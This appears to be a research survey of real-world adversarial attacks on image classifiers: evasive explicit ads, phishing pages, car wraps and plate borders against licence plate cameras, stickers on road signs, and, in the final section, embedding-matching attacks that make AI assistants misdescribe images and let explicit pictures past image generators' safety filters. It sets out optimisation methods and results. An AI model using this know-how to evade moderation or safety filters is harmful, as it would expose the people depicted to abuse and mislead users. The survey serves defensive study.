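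To check that the distortions themselves misled the filters, the researchers applied five kinds to 250 ordinary pornographic pictures and submitted the results to filters from Google and Yahoo. With suitable settings, all five made the pictures harder to detect. Yahoo had published its model, so the researchers could also examine its first layer, which detects edges. The distortions badly degraded the edge information this layer passes on. Colour changes also remove the skin tones that both filters seem to rely on.

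An advertiser can alter a picture only to a limited extent, because it has to attract customers, who must still recognise what it shows and be able to read the address, account name or QR code. All of the 250 advertisements that the researchers first collected by hand carried contact details. Such an advertiser is a content-constrained attacker in Gilmer and colleagues' classification.

The advertisers also disguised their contact details, but only in ways that still let customers reach them. Some wrote "penguin" for the messaging app QQ, whose icon is a penguin. A common open-source scanner failed to read 595 of the 1,430 QR codes in the images, but the scanner in WeChat, the app customers were likely to use, could still read them.

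### What the four filters missed

Yuan and colleagues ran all 4,353 images through four filters for explicit content.

| Filter | Images detected | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Open NSFW | 1,728 | 39.7% |
| Baidu AipImageCensor | 1,546 | 35.5% |
| Google Cloud Vision | 1,310 | 30.9% |
| Clarifai NSFW | 1,242 | 28.5% |

(The rates are as published, but Google's count gives 30.1%.) All four filters missed 35.6% of the images. If their mistakes were independent, only about 19% would have evaded all four, so the filters evidently tend to miss the same images. Even so, an operator who ran all four would have caught 64% of the images, compared with 40% for Yahoo's filter alone.

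These rates make the filters look worse than they were, because the researchers counted only images that had evaded at least one of the four. The 35.6% is therefore not the chance that a distorted advertisement gets through. If there had been one advertisement that all four filters caught for each image in the sample, including those advertisements would have raised Yahoo's detection rate to about 70% and lowered the share evading all four to about 18%. The sample also lacks pictures that the sites blocked on upload.

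Baidu's filter detected more than a third of the images, and 78% of the sample came from Baidu's own forums, so the forums were carrying some images that the company's own product could have flagged. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts that posted the images, while 399 of the 472 Weibo accounts were still active.

### A detector that looks for the least distorted region

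Yuan and colleagues built Malèna around the two things an advertiser must leave intact, the contact details and enough of the explicit picture to attract customers. The program first looks for text or a QR code and discards any image that has neither. An object recognition network then finds each person in the image and marks that person's pixels. A classifier examines each person separately, with the marked pixels as a fourth input channel alongside red, green and blue. If it judges any region explicit, the program treats the whole image as suspect. It then runs the four commercial filters and reports the image if at least one misses it.

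Noise in the background does little against this method. To evade it, the advertiser would have to distort every region that shows explicit content, which would make the picture less attractive to customers.

The classifier's training set contained 85,000 pornographic pictures and about 102,000 innocent ones, and the choice of innocent pictures strongly affected how well it told the two apart. The researchers measured how often the classifier gave a random explicit picture a higher score than a random innocent one, where guessing would give 50%. With celebrity photographs as the only innocent pictures, it did so 64% of the time. Adding women in everyday clothes raised this to 72%, and adding athletes and close-ups of body parts or clothing raised it to 94%. Without the sports pictures, the classifier had few examples from which to learn that bare skin can be innocent.

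The researchers tested the whole program on 250 evasive advertisements and 250 other images from the same sites. Of the 233 images it flagged, 212 were evasive advertisements, a precision of 91%. It found 85% of the evasive advertisements (its recall). It missed the other 38, including 26 because it did not detect the text.

The precision would not carry over to a live site, because half of the test images were evasive advertisements, compared with about one in 930 on the two sites. The program wrongly flagged 21 of the 250 other test images, or 8.4%. At that rate, four million uploads would produce roughly 340,000 false alarms. It flagged only 4,353 images in the actual collection, so its false alarm rate on ordinary uploads must have been lower than in the test. The paper describes more than 4,000 of those images as confirmed. It recommends that sites add a detector of this kind to their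 moderation, but acknowledges that an attacker who knew the design could evade it, for example by fooling the network that finds people.

### The search for near-invisible changes

The researchers also searched the images they had found for the kind of adversarial example that most of the literature studies, a high-quality picture with almost imperceptible changes. They found none that had evaded all four filters.

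Malèna might have been unable to detect images made with gradient-based attacks. To test this, Yuan and colleagues made 200 adversarial examples against Yahoo's public model with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients to search for the smallest change that fools a model. Yahoo's model classified all 200 as harmless, while Malèna detected 196. The researchers concluded that the advertisers probably chose from a fixed set of distortions and did not use gradient descent.

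The test is good evidence that Malèna would have detected pictures made to fool Yahoo's model, but it doesn't show how well Malèna resists gradient attacks. None of the 200 images targeted Malèna, and Mao and colleagues later found on commercial services that attacks that look for the smallest change transfer poorly between models.

The search for real cases has a related weakness, because it included only pictures that had evaded all four filters. A picture with a tiny change tuned to Baidu's filter would usually still be detected by the other three, so the search would have excluded it. By eye, it would have looked like an ordinary picture that one filter happened to miss.

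### Phishing pages that confused a commercial detector

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) found similar habits among phishers. A phishing page imitates the login page of a bank or other company to steal passwords. Some security companies now detect such pages with software that checks whether a page looks like that of a well-known brand, as *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes.

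The detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied combines several image classifiers, for tasks such as recognising logos and finding login forms. It scores each page, blocks or allows it accordingly, and sends pages with inconclusive scores to human analysts. In July 2022 it processed hundreds of thousands of pages. The researchers considered only pages imitating the 40 most targeted websites, and 9,174 of these pages had inconclusive scores. Two researchers looked through the screenshots of these for possible adversarial examples, and stopped after 4,600, when they had 100 candidates. The other 4,500 they viewed had inconclusive scores for other reasons, such as a new logo that was missing from the detector's training data.

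The 100 candidates relied on simple tricks. The phisher had changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, the logo was blurry on 23, and something had been cropped on 20. Sixteen pages left out the company's name and 13 had no logo. Phishers have used some of these methods against text recognition software for decades. Like the advertisements, the pages still have to work on people, since few will enter a password on a page that no longer looks like their bank's.

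The researchers also searched a public database of more than 1,600 reported AI failures. They found two reports for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

Apruzzese and colleagues say they are confident in their conclusion but can't be certain, because the only sure way to know how somebody made an image is to ask them. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes the result more firmly in its guide to attacks on machine learning, writing that the attackers "do not employ optimization-based attacks". The sample doesn't support such a firm statement, because the analysts received only the pages to which the detector gave uncertain scores. If a phisher had used gradients to make a page score as clearly harmless, it would have gone through without review.

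### Evasion since then

Crude distortions can still get some pornographic images past commercial filters. *Old Tricks, New Models* tested moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon and Google on 1,000 pornographic images and counted how many flagged images each service accepted after a simple alteration. One fixed colour change got 44% of the flagged images past Amazon, 8% past OpenAI and 6% past Google. The researchers also added noise, limiting it so that the altered image had a computed similarity to the original of at least 0.6, where 1 means identical. One type of noise got 46% past Amazon and just over 30% past each of the other two. These rates are not comparable with those of Yuan and colleagues, who started from images that had already evaded a filter rather than images that the service had flagged.

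The success rate also depended on what the images showed. The colour change that got 8% of pornographic images past OpenAI's service worked on 35% of flagged images in a collection that also covered violence and self-harm. An operator therefore can't assume that a filter tested on nudity is equally hard to evade with other material.

Those were researchers' tests, and there is less evidence of what offenders now do. Meta's *Taking Action Against ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2025) describes advertisers of apps that create fake nude pictures of real people. Some avoid Meta's nudity detection by using harmless pictures in their advertisements. The filter classifies these pictures correctly, so making it more robust would not help. Meta has to recognise what the advertisements sell. In 2026 Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* counted 11,336 such advertisements since February.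 Meta eventually removed 85.7% of them and took no action on 1,616. The count doesn't show how many got through because of their pictures.

Phishers can also hide the harmful page from detectors. *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) studied phishing messages that passed every security layer at five companies over ten months and were then reported by their recipients. The researchers had to build their own software to get around cloaking, in which a site shows the harmful page only to likely victims, so a classifier may receive a harmless one.

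Offenders use similar tricks in text. *EvoHarmBench* (2026) collects 5,002 messages that escaped moderation on shopping, social media and local service platforms before users reported them. The writers had substituted similar-sounding words, split characters apart, inserted symbols or used code words.

Criminals have used equally simple methods against face recognition. NIST reports that ID.me, which verifies identities for US state agencies, detected more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. To claim unemployment benefits, people wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures and videos of somebody else. Federal prosecutors later accused a New Jersey man of using wigs to get fake driving licences verified, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

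### Whether gradient attacks matter

Some practitioners conclude from such cases that defences against gradient attacks are a poor use of money. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account of Microsoft's own security tests, partly supports this view. The testers found that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient methods and sometimes better, including on models that process images. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns network intrusion detection, repeats a statement from Apruzzese and colleagues that nobody has concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a system, but it adds no new observations.

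The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because a successful subtle attack looks like an ordinary image and an ordinary mistake by the filter, while people notice a blurred logo or a picture covered in noise. Both main studies would probably have missed some subtle attacks, for the reasons given above. Still, if gradient attacks had been common among the advertisers or phishers, some clumsy ones should have turned up, and none did.

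The effort required is the better explanation for their absence. An attacker who can get past a filter by blurring a logo has no reason to learn about gradients, and making a change subtle also has drawbacks. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) compared attacks by whether the change survives image compression, escapes automatic detection and escapes human notice. They found that existing methods tend to do well on one of these by sacrificing the others.

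Large platforms also make it harder to find a working image by trial and error. Apruzzese and colleagues, who include a Meta employee, report that a spammer's post on Facebook reaches the content classifier only after checks for automation, fake accounts and suspicious behaviour. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which check was responsible.

Attackers use the easiest method that works, so if filters could recognize images despite crude changes such as noise and blur, attackers would have a reason to try something else. Subtle attacks on commercial services are already feasible. The best recent query attack needed only about 20 queries, though it counted any wrong label as a success, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports subtle images that got past the content filters of commercial AI models.

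Cheaper computation may not change the attackers' choice much, however. In a discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues reprint, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that optimising an adversarial example takes less effort than building a tool that produces many different attacks with no common feature for the defender to block. He bet that Sophos would block most of the published attacks within hours if somebody used them on a large scale. He was talking about malware, but advertisers who post thousands of pictures have a similar problem. A harasser who needs to get only one picture past a filter does not, and a ready-made tool may be enough.

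A contest that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed shows how hard it is to compare the effort that attacks take. Contestants had to alter the code of ten phishing pages so that they evaded seven detectors while looking the same. The winning team used 320 queries, but its two members submitted their final entry on day 42. The third-place contestant used 608 queries, worked alone and finished on day 12. The fourth-place team made 9,982 queries, but probably with little human work because it had automated them. Research papers often measure effort in queries, which would rank the fourth team's attack as the most demanding of the three, although it may have been the easiest for a criminal who can send queries freely.

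The slogan about gradients also leaves out attackers who optimise without them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes to a file and keeps whichever works best. A spammer could do much the same with pictures by posting variants and noting which ones stay up. The 1,238 variants of one picture on Tieba may have been produced this way, although the advertisers may only have wanted to avoid software that blocks exact copies.

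## Patterns on cars, clothes and road signs that mislead cameras

The advertisers and phishers in the previous section sent a finished image to the filter. Someone who wants to mislead a street camera can only change an object in front of it, and cannot control how the camera photographs that object. A licence plate reader may photograph the same car from 5 metres or 15, from the left or the right, at noon or under a street lamp.

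In early attacks, printed adversarial photographs could fool a classifier through a phone camera held roughly straight in front of them, but a different angle or different lighting often removed the effect. According to *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), some researchers concluded from this that physical attacks were no real threat.

### Averaging over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, found a way around the problem, which they call expectation over transformation. The attacker stops optimising for one photograph and instead minimises the average loss over many possible views:

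$$\min_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[L\big(t(x'), y_{\text{target}}\big) + \lambda \, d\big(t(x'), t(x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is the original surface and $x'$ the altered one. Each transformation $t$ is one way the surface might appear to the camera, such as rotated, further away, in dimmer light or with sensor noise, and $T$ is the range of views the attacker expects. The second term, $d$, measures how different the altered surface looks, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The attacker's program can't check every view, so at each step it samples a few at random and follows the average of their gradients. Averaging mostly cancels changes that help from one angle but hurt from another, so the changes that build up are those that help from nearly every view.

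For solid objects, $t$ includes rendering a 3D model of the object from a random viewpoint. Athalye and colleagues used this to make a 3D-printed turtle that an ImageNet classifier labelled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs from different angles, and "turtle" in two. The attack worked less well on a printed baseball, which the classifier labelled "espresso" in 59 photographs and correctly in ten. The researchers had the classifier's weights and scored each photograph separately.

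### Why the patterns are large and visible

The more views a pattern has to work from, the larger the change it needs. Athalye and colleagues found that a pattern needed a smaller change to withstand rotations of up to 30 degrees than to withstand rotation, shifts and resizing together. In their simulations, the average change per pixel was about a hundred times greater for solid objects than for flat images. When the camera is twice as far away, four neighbouring points of the pattern blend into one pixel of the photograph, so faint noise averages out and only broad, high-contrast shapes remain.

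The attacker also controls only part of the picture. In the linear classifier from the first section, moving every value by 8 in 255 lowered the score by 4.7. With the same budget, a pattern that fills 5% of the picture could lower it by only 0.24. To lower it by 4.7, the pattern would need changes of about 160 in 255. Physical patterns therefore fall far outside any small budget. They are still adversarial examples in the unrestricted sense, because a person can still recognize a garish car as a car.

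Clothing was among the first uses of these patterns. *This colourful picture is like an invisibility cloak for AI* (Tangermann, 2019) describes a printed patch from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, that hid a person wearing it around their neck from object recognition software. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) reported seeing a shirt by Simon Weckert work. A demonstration can show that a garment works sometimes, but measuring how often would take repeated trials with different wearers, distances and cameras. Cloth adds another difficulty because it folds as the wearer moves.

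### A wrapped car in front of a Flock camera

Flock Safety runs a network of licence plate cameras in the United States, over 100,000 of them according to The Blaze. OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) reports that the cameras capture billions of plates a month, along with each car's make, model, colour and any alterations. Police can search the records to see where a driver has been. Police leaders credit the cameras with finding stolen vehicles and missing people, while privacy campaigners want them removed.

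Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional in Kansas City, started a project called noRecognition to let people avoid this tracking. His software tests a pattern on a detector and, if the detector still recognises the object, adjusts the pattern and tests it again. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports a total of about 31 million tests. Swearingen says the resulting patterns defeat all 11 open-source detection algorithms he tried, including software used in systems associated with Flock.

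Those 11 detectors are stand-ins for a finished product, which may use different weights, other sensors and its own rules about when to save a picture. Swearingen therefore also tried the real product. With Donut Media, which filmed the experiment, he wrapped a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a noRecognition design and tested it on one of Flock's own cameras. At the Def Con security conference in August 2026, he told the audience that the test had shown the wrap to work.

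Carscoops' fuller account, *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), reports that the camera failed to trigger only after the team had wrapped the windows as well as the bodywork, which blocked the driver's view. Without a wrap, the camera detected a vehicle with over 90% confidence. According to Swearingen, it saves no photograph below 75%, so the wrap had to push the confidence under that threshold. Wrapping the bodywork alone did not achieve this, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect at all, apparently because the camera also responds to details such as the wheels and the car's heat.

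The attack succeeded against a deployed camera, but the result is narrow. A car without visible windows looks less like a car whatever is printed on it. Carscoops doesn't mention a test with a plain wrap over the same surfaces, so it is hard to know how much of the effect came from the pattern. The article also doesn't report how many passes the team made or include a response from Flock, so Swearingen is the only source for the 75% threshold.

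Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that a person may review a misread plate, but if a car never triggers the camera, there is no saved photograph to review. A camera that records continuously still captures the car, as TechSpot points out, and a person can easily find a wrapped Yaris in the footage.

### Plate patterns, tested on stand-in readers

Other projects try to make a car's plate unreadable to software. In a video with about 3 million views, the musician and technologist Benn Jordan trains a model to produce faint noise for a plate. According to The Decoder's *YouTuber draws attention to AI-powered mass vehicle surveillance*, YOLOv8 and OpenALPR, neither of which is a Flock camera, misread or miss the plate, while people can still read it. Max Harari's project, described in The Blaze, puts a grey pattern on the frame around the plate to try to suppress detection.

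The best measurements are in Kalidasu and Ganapathy's *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates* (2026). They printed a patterned border that sits behind the plate and covers none of it, and tested it on fast-alpr, an open-source plate reader whose weights they had. They photographed the car from up to 50 feet away, from different sides and in four kinds of light. The border cut the rate of correct readings by 49.2% across all the photographs and by 60% in full sunlight. Pasting the same border into photographs by computer cut the rate by 72.5%, so printing and real light weakened the attack. They optimised the border by averaging over views, and when they left perspective out of the optimisation, the reader got about twice as many plates right.

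A second border was meant to make the reader report a specific false number that differed from the real one by only two characters. It worked in 13.8% of photographs.

At night with a camera flash, the first border increased correct readings by 35%. A plate's coating reflects the flash straight back, which makes the characters very clear once the software has found the plate. Kalidasu and Ganapathy think the border helped the software find it. This is a serious weakness for anyone hoping to avoid cameras that have their own light. The researchers did not test infrared cameras.

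The attack cost under $100, and commercial AI coding assistants wrote all of the code. Because of that, the two researchers withheld their software and chose not to try the border on commercial readers. They do not claim the border would work on another reader or even another car. The wrapped Yaris is therefore the only evidence against Flock's own product.

### What the law says about altered plates

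Swearingen left the licence plate uncovered because obscuring one is illegal, as Graham Cluley explains in his account of the project. It is still unsettled whether a wrap designed to defeat surveillance software could itself be an offence.

The rules for the area around the plate differ by state. Texas prohibits stickers, coatings and lighted devices that interfere with reading a plate. Kalidasu and Ganapathy argue that their border is none of these. They cite *United States v. Granado*, which held that a plate frame is not an "insignia" under the Texas statute, and two other cases in which courts held that a frame can be illegal if it covers any of the plate's text. Their border covers no text, but those cases concerned ordinary frames, and a court might view a border meant to cause misreadings differently.

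*The Sticker That Blinds Flock's AI* (2026), by DeFlockILM, a group campaigning to remove the cameras around Wilmington, praises Jordan's video but tells readers not to put such a pattern on a plate. North Carolina requires plates to be legible and unobstructed, and the group says that using the pattern is "almost certainly illegal here". It adds that a modified plate would only make the car more interesting to the police.

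### Published sign attacks on four commercial cars

Researchers have studied attacks on road signs for longer than attacks on plates, and have mostly tested them on academic models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried the published attacks on commercially sold cars. They borrowed or rented four recent cars, each from one of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. By agreement with the manufacturers, they don't reveal which car gave which result.

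Wang and colleagues chose three attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, whose inventors had all reported that their stickers could hide a sign from models other than the one used to design them. None of the inventors had published code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with the inventors' advice. They built each attack on two surrogate models and put the results on stop signs and 25 mph signs. Then they drove each car towards the signs it could recognise, three times per combination, on the empty roof of a parking structure. An attack counted as a success if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

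All the cars recognised every unaltered sign. Of the 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, sign and car, two worked all three times, both on the stop sign and the same car, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, against an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the original papers. FTE had the highest published success rate, 89.8%, and had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its inventors' test, but it failed on all four cars here.

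The original papers mostly scored single video frames, while Wang and colleagues scored whole approaches, so the two averages are not strictly comparable. Three runs are also too few to settle any one combination, since an attack that works on 60% of approaches would fail three times in a row about 6% of the time. But 84 failures in 90 runs leave little doubt that these attacks seldom carry over. The claim that the results cover at least 33.2% of the systems sold in the United States in 2023 is overstated, because it counts every sale by five brands, although the researchers tested only one model each from four of them.

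### How a car's memory changes the result

Wang and colleagues noticed that some cars kept displaying a sign after it was out of view. To study this, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had stood. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds and cleared it only when they passed that spot. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from one frame to the next, typically keeps a lost object for three seconds at most.

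With such a memory, a sticker that hides a sign has to work the whole way, because one clear second is enough for the car to store the sign. A fake sign has to fool the car only once. Suppose the car has $m$ chances to store a sign on its way in, and the attack succeeds at chance $j$ with probability $f_j$. If the chances are independent, then

$$P(\text{sign stays hidden}) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j, \qquad P(\text{fake sign appears}) = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - f_j).$$

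With five chances and a 50% success rate at each, hiding a sign works 3% of the time and faking one works 97% of the time. The number of chances is $m = d/(vt)$, where $d$ is the distance from which the car can detect the sign, $v$ is the car's speed and $t$ is the time it needs to store a detection.

Wang and colleagues then printed the hiding attacks and tested them at different distances from a stop sign, against the models the attacks were designed for. The last column gives the result of a version of the formula, averaged over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of up to a second.

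| Attack | Frames in which the sign was hidden | Weakest distance range | Estimated success over the whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% (5–10 m) | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% (5–10 m) | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% (15–20 m) | 5.2% |

The RP2 attack hid the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres, but the car would have detected the sign clearly once it was closer. Against six other models, the three attacks hid the sign in 39.1% of frames on average, and their estimated success rate over a whole approach was 12.6%.

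These estimates are probably somewhat low. An attack that works at one distance is more likely to work at the next, so the chances are not independent. The rooftop test also made hiding the sign harder than it would be on a road, because the cars drove at 5 mph for safety. By the formula, this gave them six times as many chances to store the sign as they would have had at 30 mph.

Memory also cannot explain all of the failed attacks. The one car that did not store signs resisted every attack, while the car that two attacks fooled did store them. Wang and colleagues call memory one potential major factor, and another obvious one is the difficulty of transferring an attack to a hidden model. They could not find out why one car was so much more vulnerable, and they reported the weakness to its manufacturer.

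Fake signs look more dangerous than hidden ones by this reasoning. SIB can both hide and fake a stop sign, and its estimated success rate against other models was 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for faking. The researchers did not try fake signs on the four cars, so the 64.2% estimate still needs to be tested on a real product.

A pattern may not need to be optimised to create a false obstacle. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes tests on systems that judge distance by comparing the pictures from two cameras. Repeated shapes disrupt the comparison because each one looks like the next. When the researchers projected a checkerboard onto the back of a vehicle, the system behind it underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger braking. Fences and other objects with repeating patterns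 can cause the same error by accident. The team built defences that recognise repetition and tested them in simulation and on a real vehicle at a closed site.

### One clear view is enough

The wrapped Yaris faced much the same difficulty as the stickers on the stop sign. If Swearingen is right about the 75% threshold, the camera may save a photograph after a single moment above it, and a wrap that works only at some moments does not hide the car. Borders around license plates have the same problem. Suppose a plate reader gets 80% of frames right and a border halves that to 40%. Over five independent frames, the reader would still get the plate right at least once 92% of the time. The true figure would be lower because real frames resemble each other, and the software would have to pick the right reading from among the wrong ones. Even so, halving the accuracy on single photographs falls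 far short of making a passing car untraceable.

Swearingen had two advantages over the sign attackers. He could cover almost the whole object, whereas their stickers had to leave the sign recognisable. His team could also read the camera's confidence and change the wrap after a failure, while Wang and colleagues tested finished designs and saw only whether the sign appeared on the car's display. An ordinary driver passing a Flock camera gets no feedback on whether a wrap has worked.

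It is easier to make a camera detect something that isn't there than to hide something from it, on clothes as well as on roads. At an earlier Def Con, the designer Kate Rose presented dresses and shirts printed with what look like licence plates. *This Hacker Fools License Plate Readers with Fashion*, in Tom's Guide, describes them as a way to confuse plate readers. The wearer stays visible, and the software only has to read the fabric as a plate in one frame to add a false entry to the records.

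## Attacks on AI assistants that describe images

General AI assistants now do much of the work of the labelling services described earlier. People ask ChatGPT which watch to buy, and users of the social network X ask its built-in assistant, Grok, whether a news photograph is real. Image generators use similar models to screen pictures submitted for editing. An assistant answers in full sentences, often with reasons, so its mistakes can be harder to spot than a wrong label in a list.

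The attacks below make an assistant misrecognise a picture. The assistant still follows its instructions and safety rules, but applies them to something the picture doesn't show.

### How an assistant turns a picture into words

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, divide a typical assistant of this kind into three parts. An image encoder splits the picture into small patches and converts them into vectors, lists of numbers that represent what the patches show. A projector translates the vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model then writes an answer from the translated vectors and the user's question. With $f$ for the encoder, $M$ for the projector and $L$ for the language model, the answer to a question $T$ about an image $I$ is

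$$y = L\big(M(f(I)),\, T\big).$$

All the language model's information about the picture comes through $f(I)$. If an attacker can make $f(I)$ resemble the vector of a different picture, the assistant will describe that other picture.

Companies keep their encoders secret, so the attacker works with public ones, usually versions of CLIP. CLIP's training gives a photograph and its caption similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

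$$\text{Sim}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\| \, \|v\|},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The attacker picks a source image, which people will see, and a target image, whose description the assistant should give. The attack then looks for an image $x$ close to the source whose vector matches the target's under every encoder in a set $E$:

$$\max_{\|x - x_{\text{source}}\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \sum_{f \in E} \text{Sim}\big(f(x), f(x_{\text{target}})\big).$$

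The search uses projected gradient descent and randomly alters the image before each step to help the result transfer to other models. The target can also be a phrase, because CLIP gives texts and images comparable vectors.

To fool a closed assistant, an attacker has to change the image enough to move the vector that the assistant's own encoder produces, and the new vector has to change what the language model writes. Zhang and colleagues show why one public encoder may be a poor guide to another. They compared the most important fifth of an image's patches for SigLIP with the most important fifth for each of two versions of CLIP, another public encoder. On average, the shared patches made up 16% of the patches in either selection for one CLIP version and 10% for the other. Two random selections would give about 11%. Much of what an attack on one encoder changes can therefore be in parts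 of the picture that hardly affect another.

### Two surrogates against one

Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, measured how much a second surrogate helps. They attacked shopping agents, programs that look at a screenshot of an online shop and choose what to click. Each of their 200 test cases had a cheap item, an expensive item and an instruction such as "buy the cheapest". The attacker sells the expensive item and may change only its picture, by up to 8/255. The attack optimises the picture to get that item clicked and to move the picture's vector towards the average vector of 500 cheap products.

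| What the attacker did | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Added a visible "Best Deal" label | 19% | 15% | 13% |
| Optimised the picture on one surrogate | 13% | 11% | 9% |
| Optimised the picture on two surrogates | 41% | 39% | 35% |

The figures measure how often the agent chose the expensive item. With one surrogate, the optimised picture did worse than a printed slogan, but with two it did about twice as well. When the attacker had the agent's own model, adding the second surrogate only raised success from 76% to 82%, so it seems mainly to help the attack transfer.

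In a smaller test, Qian and Kang tried their images on agents with different encoders. The attack succeeded 82% of the time with CLIP, 52% with EVA-CLIP, 45% with SigLIP and 39% with InternViT. Using an encoder other than CLIP therefore gives a company some protection, but an attacker can add other public encoders to the set used to make the images.

The closed models in this test were already old in 2026. The attacker also had to know the layout of the page, and the agent made a single choice from a still picture. On one of the open agents, a fairly simple safeguard, a separate step that checked the price before the agent clicked, cut the attack's success rate from 82% to 12%. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary pages from 96% to 88%. Adversarially trained encoders only reduced the attack's success rate to between 53% and 58%.

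### Borrowing an assistant's authority

In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, four researchers at ETH Zurich tested the embedding-matching attack on six assistants. They argue that a false claim becomes more believable when a trusted assistant makes it. Platforms also use these models for moderation, so a picture can seem acceptable because a model did not refuse to process it.

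The attacker can only obtain answers that the assistant would give if the image really showed the target. No picture will make an assistant with access to the news announce that Elon Musk has died. But an attacker can post a headline about the death of an unnamed billionaire, alter the accompanying image so that Grok mistakes it for a photograph of Musk, and ask Grok "who is it?" Grok names Musk, and readers who see the headline above the answer wrongly conclude for themselves that he has died.

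Gilmer and colleagues had found no compelling case of an attacker who needs to make undetectable changes to an image. The ETH Zurich researchers argue that false fact-checks are such a case, because users must not suspect that the assistant is responding to a different picture. The argument is strongest for famous photographs, which many people know. With most other pictures, users have no original to compare the image with, so it only has to look ordinary.

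The researchers ran the attack for 15,000 steps per image, usually with a budget of 8/255. The table gives the results of their two tests on recognising events and people.

| Assistant | Called a real news photograph fake | Failed to name the right person | Named the attacker's choice of person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 100% | 84% | 22% |
| Grok 4.2 | 98% | 96% | 54% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 68% | 96% | 36% |
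| GPT 5.4 | 68% | declines to name people | declines to name people |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48% | 88% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38% | declines to name people | declines to name people |

(For Gemini, the first column is for Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview and the others are for Gemini 3.1 Pro.)

For the first column, the researchers took eight photographs of well-documented events, including the moon landing and the assassination of John F. Kennedy, and altered them to match the phrase "fake news". They asked each assistant five times whether each picture was authentic. The results are hard to interpret because the researchers really had altered the pictures. When ChatGPT answered that the moon landing image "appears altered / synthetic", it was correct. A useful control would have been the same photographs with equally strong noise aimed at an unrelated target. Without one, we can't easily tell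 how many of the answers came from the phrase and how many from visible tampering. In either case, a user could take the answer as support for a conspiracy theory.

The test on people avoids this problem. The researchers altered photographs of ten celebrities to make assistants mistake each person for each of the other nine, which gave 90 images. Stopping an assistant from giving the right name was much easier than making it give a particular wrong one. GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 do not appear in these results because they refused to identify anyone, but they did not refuse reliably. When the researchers altered a screenshot of a newspaper report on the death of the actor Ahn Sung-ki to match a picture of Musk, both assistants named Musk every time, although the article gave Ahn's name.

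### Medicines, watches and filters

The potential harm is more direct when people ask for advice. The researchers altered a picture of Roaccutane, an acne medicine that can cause birth defects, to match a prenatal supplement. Five of the six assistants called it safe during pregnancy in all five attempts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the medicine and warned against it. Grok also endorsed a deadly death cap mushroom after the researchers altered its picture to match an edible oyster mushroom.

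In a shopping test, all the assistants chose a $440 watch over a $50 one. After the researchers altered the cheaper watch's picture to match a Rolex, all the assistants chose the cheaper watch. A seller can also use the attack to harm a competitor. Altering a picture of an Apple Watch to match a toy watch made of candy, with a perturbation budget of only 4/255, made most of the assistants reject it. These were single demonstrations with pictures the researchers chose by hand, so they show that the attack can work but not how often.

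The researchers also ran larger tests on filters. Three image generators refused to make cartoon versions of ten explicit photographs. The researchers then made 100 altered versions that matched pictures of dolls or teddy bears. Two commercial nudity detectors classed the altered images as neutral, and the generators accepted between 70% and 100% of the requests, depending on the generator and the toy. In a related test, Grok's image generator accepted requests to remove clothing from AI-generated pictures of men but refused them for women. After the researchers altered the pictures of women to match pictures of men, it accepted 81 of 100 requests. The researchers checked a random sample of the resulting images and confirmed that they still showed the original subject. Gemini's rule against editing pictures of public figures failed for 86 of 100 altered photographs.

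When the attack makes the filter mistake a nude for a doll, the filter approves the image, but the generator still draws a cartoon of the person. The researchers suggest that this happens because the filter depends on the image's vector, while the generator works from the visible content. The attack changes the vector and leaves most of the visible content alone.

### Where the attack fails

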